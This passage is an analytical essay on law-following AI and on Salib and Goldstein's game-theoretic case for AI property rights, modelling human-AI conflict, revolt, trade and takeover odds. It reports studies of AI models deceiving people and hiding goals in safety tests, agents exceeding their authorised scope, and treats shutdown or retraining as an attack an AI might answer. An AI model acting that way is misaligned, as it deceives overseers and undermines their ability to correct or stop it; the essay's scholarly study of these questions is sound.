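An AI that obeys the law restrains people who are subject to the law more than those who can change it. In the 1690s, such an AI working as a customs officer would have refused to collect duties after Parliament's grant ran out. But it would also have carried out Parliament's decision to pay the bankers half the interest Charles II had promised them. A ruler who controlled the courts could get a judge to declare his order lawful, and one who controlled the AI could retrain it. The protection therefore depends on who may change the AI and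 who interprets the law for it. O'Keefe and colleagues call their proposal only a first step, and O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, still describe such systems cautiously, as "plausibly desirable".

Current evidence supports using tests to find faults in an AI, but not to certify that it is safe. Salib and Goldstein cite experiments in which AI models deceived people when this served the models' goals, and others suggesting that a model may hide its real goals during safety tests. The experiments date from 2024 and early 2025, but the agents that exceeded their authorised scope in the 2026 incidents were newer systems.

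Even if an AI behaves the same way in tests and in use, and makes no wrongful seizures in 1,000 independent test cases, we can be 95 per cent confident only that its error rate is below about 0.3 per cent. At a rate just under that, it would make almost 3,000 wrongful seizures in a million cases. It is also very hard to stage a convincing test of the most important situation, in which the enforcer could take everything and nobody could stop it. Limiting what it can take is therefore safer than relying on tests of its honesty.

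### AI systems as owners

AI systems could also be the ones who lose property. As Salib and Goldstein point out, an AI can't make enforceable contracts under present law, and its owner can take whatever it earns, break any promise to it or delete it. They ask what would happen if an AI had goals that people didn't share and enough power to threaten them, but not enough to defeat them at little cost. They count shutting an AI down or retraining it as an attack, and use these illustrative payoffs:

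| What happens | Humans | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Neither attacks | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Only humans attack | 5,000 | 0 |
| Only the AI attacks | 0 | 5,000 |
| Both attack | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. They therefore both attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000.

Salib and Goldstein argue that a ban on deleting AIs would not reliably prevent revolt. Humans could still make an AI work for them, but they would have to treat it well enough that it preferred obedience to revolt. In their example, humans would have to give the AI more than 1,000 of the 5,000 payoff they would otherwise get, and keep more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement to leaving the AI alone. If they had only 3,999 to divide, they could not do both. A promise to treat the AI well would also be hard to believe, because humans would gain by breaking it.

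Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damage. An AI could then invent a vaccine in return for computing power to use as it liked. In their example, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each has earned more than the 5,000 it could get from a successful attack.

This total ignores discounting. Salib and Goldstein think discounting would generally just increase the number of trades required, but it can also make any number of trades insufficient. If the discount factor from one trade to the next is d, an endless series of trades is worth 3/(1 − d), which is more than 5,000 only if d is above 0.9994. With d at 0.999, trade is worth at most 3,000, however long it lasts. If the two sides trade every day, they need an annual discount factor of about 0.8, which a patient state might have, but if they trade once a year, they need 0.9994,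 which is hardly realistic.

Mutual attack also remains possible, because a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading. Let V be the value of all future trade and p the chance that the other side will trade. Trading is the better choice if

pV > 5,000p + 1,000(1 − p).

Each side has to be about 91 per cent sure that the other will trade if V is 5,100, but only about 17 per cent sure if V is 10,000. Salib and Goldstein think the law can help create this confidence, and cite Hadfield and Weingast's work on law as a way to coordinate. They would grant AIs rights early, while AIs are still weak. Humans would then be giving up labour they could have taken for nothing, which would show that they meant to cooperate. But honouring small contracts with a weak AI is limited evidence of how a state would treat a rich one.

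### Could a state keep its promise to an AI?

Salib and Goldstein accept that neither humans nor AIs can credibly promise not to capture or destroy the courts. They also consider whether a government could tax AIs so heavily that their rights became worthless. They answer that few governments do this to foreign companies or immigrants, who often can't vote either, because it would destroy the gains from dealing with them. But a foreign company can often leave, and it may have a home government that will defend it. An AI whose computers are all in one country may have neither protection.

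The danger grows as the AI gets richer. Suppose d is 0.9995. Future trade is then worth about 6,000 to the state, which is more than it would gain from an attack. After 2,000 trades, an AI that has saved all its earnings also has 6,000. If it keeps saving, the state will gain more by taking the money than by trading with the AI forever. The AI could reduce this risk by spending its earnings as it goes, but then it couldn't save for large investments.

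After 1688, England's lenders were safer because they had allies in Parliament, and Díaz's favoured firms protected themselves by paying generals and governors. Salib and Goldstein take no firm position on political rights for AIs, but suggest that the law could forbid AIs to buy political influence or weapons. Such a ban would be a sensible way to protect humans, but it would deny AIs some of the main ways in which owners have made rulers keep their promises. The people who profit from trading with AIs might defend them instead, as B may defend A in the two-group game.

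That support might disappear after a scare. Salib and Goldstein write that if AIs tried and failed to take over, their rights would probably not stop humans from getting rid of them. They say this to reassure people who fear that granting rights early would be irreversible. But it also gives AIs less reason to rely on those rights, especially since an AI could lose them because of what another AI did.

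*Against Coercion* (2026) would give an AI inalienable ownership of its weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) and the computing resources it needs. A state that can amend its laws could still revoke that ownership. The paper argues that AIs would have reason to keep their side of the bargain because they would want protection from each other as well as from humans. This is close to Hobbes's case for a sovereign, but it doesn't give AIs a reason to prefer a human one.

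*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) proposes giving humans an absolute right to have their states protect them from AI harms, and using due process to balance any AI rights against that right. Independent judges could make arbitrary shutdowns less likely, although the state would still control the off-switch.

Even a peace that both sides keep might leave humans with little. Salib and Goldstein give an example in which war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can then expect 40 per cent from war, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives each more than that. If the AI's chance of winning rose to 90 per cent, it could expect 72 per cent from war and humans 8 per cent. Both would still prefer peace, but only if it gave humans between 8 and 28 per cent.

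Humans who foresaw this might attack while the odds were still even. Fighting now would give them an expected 40 of the 100 total resources. To get at least that much without fighting, they would need the total to grow to about 143 if their share were 28 per cent, or to 500 if it were 8 per cent. Salib and Goldstein think trade avoids this problem because it makes both sides richer, but that depends on whether wealth grows fast enough compared with the AI's power. They would also strengthen human defences and limit AIs' ability to improve themselves. They concede that trade would not restrain an AI that could win with trivial losses and needed nothing from people.
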